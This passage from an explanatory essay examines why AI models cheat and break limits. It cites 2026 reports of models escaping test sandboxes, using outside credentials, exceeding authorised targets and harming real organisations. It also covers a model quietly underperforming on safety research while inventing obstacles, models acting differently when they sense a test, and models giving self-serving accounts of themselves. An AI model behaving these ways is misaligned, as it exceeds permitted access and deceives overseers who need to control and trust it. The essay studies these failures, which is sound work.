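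Both explanations predict that permission will help, so the experiment does not decide between them. If the cause is a shared feature, the misconduct should spread mainly to acts that resemble cheating, but if the cause is a dishonest character, it might spread to any vice that such characters have in stories. This difference is hard to test because human writing has already linked these vices, so almost any two of them share something.

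Two other explanations are possible, but each needs a further assumption to account for the effect of one line of instructions. The model might have learned to want reward, as Cohen expects of advanced agents, and sabotaged the detector to protect its chances of getting it. But the model trained with permission to cheat earned its rewards in the same way, so it should have come to want reward just as much. A simpler explanation is that training on code made the model behave worse in general, but this should have affected the model trained with permission too.

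### Rates from 2026

The laboratories' recent reports include several measurements of how often models break limits to finish a task. Most come from tests designed to elicit this behavior, and none shows how often models cheat during training.

In November 2026 Anthropic tested its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off computer environment meant to contain everything the model should use. The figures below for this test come from Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), and *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports the same improvement. OpenAI gave its models difficult or impossible tasks, without the safeguards used in its products, to see whether they would go beyond the target they had permission to work on.

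| Test | Model | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Used credentials or files from outside the sandbox | Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
| | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| | Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |
| Went beyond the authorised target | GPT-5.6 Sol | 48% |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 0% |

The rates can fall a great deal from one model to the next. They cannot be compared between companies, because the tasks and limits differed.

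Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and Anthropic's usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. In 9 of 43 attempts, or 21 per cent, the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations. With so few attempts, the underlying rate could easily be anywhere between 11 and 35 per cent.

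In four other cases, Claude models were told that they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet, and they gained unauthorised access to outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as severe. Unlike the StarCraft soldiers who left their battlefield, these models could damage real systems.

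Rates from ordinary work are far lower. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that certain unwanted actions occurred in fewer than 0.01 per cent of the completions (single responses) it monitored, and that these actions served the user's task, with no sign of a separate goal. But a long task can require hundreds of responses. If each of 200 responses carried an independent risk of 0.01 per cent, about 2 per cent of such tasks would include an unwanted action.

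Low rates in tests may also make models look better behaved than they are, because models increasingly notice that they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, draws on Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2. In 43 per cent of the transcripts, the model's internal activity suggested that it treated the situation as a test and let this influence a choice, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5. As cheema reasonably complains, Anthropic says little about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much, so nobody outside the company can correct the 3.1 per cent for it.

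OpenAI found a different problem in GPT-6 Astra, the model that never went beyond its authorised target. According to *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), the model did worse work on some safety research without saying so. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 10 per cent of the graded items when the work was described as safety research and about 16 per cent when it was described as capabilities research. GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

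The model's weaker work coincided with ethical doubts. Many of the tasks involved work such as teaching models to avoid monitoring, and OpenAI accepts that an open refusal would arguably have been right. But the model did not refuse openly, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed what it was doing. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause. Training may have linked the description of the work with something the model had learned to avoid, or strengthened an objection it had picked up from human writing. It would be premature to call this reward hacking, because the finding does not show that the weaker work earned more reward.

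### What carries over from small agents

An agent can change its behaviour under test without using a language model or understanding what a test is. Dharna and colleagues recall an experiment on digital organisms by Wilke and colleagues, who wanted to remove every mutant that copied itself faster than its parent and tested each mutant in a separate environment. Because selection kept the organisms that passed, they evolved to recognise the inputs of the test environment and stop copying there, then copied quickly everywhere else.

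Training therefore works in the same basic way at every scale, by keeping whatever scored well. Values learned early also persisted in Brown and Young's maze agents, and a language model starts reinforcement learning with a vast number of associations already learned. The obvious precautions carry over to language models too. Wider safety training helped Anthropic's model for much the same reason that moving the coin helped in CoinRun. Both changes made training cover more of the situations in which the lesson would matter.

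But nobody can list a language model's features the way Brown and Young listed colours and shapes. Those features might include honesty, permission and countless other things, so a description like "acting against the user's wishes" is a researcher's guess at what the model responds to.

A more important difference is that ignorance of the goal no longer explains the failure. The CoinRun agent gave no sign of knowing that its designers cared about the coin. A language model can often explain exactly what a programmer wants from a test, and then cheat on it. Rewarding cheating can strengthen the model's tendency to cheat while leaving its knowledge of the intended goal intact. A clearer description of the task will help when the model has misunderstood, but may do nothing when it has understood and cheats anyway.

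The same knowledge also makes new remedies possible. One sentence telling a language model what was allowed changed what it learned from the same kind of reward. Researchers could not have explained to the mouse in the maze that the cheese was in the corner only by coincidence. They can also ask a language model why it did something, but its answer is a product of training too, and a model that has learned to pretend may give the answer its developers hope to hear.
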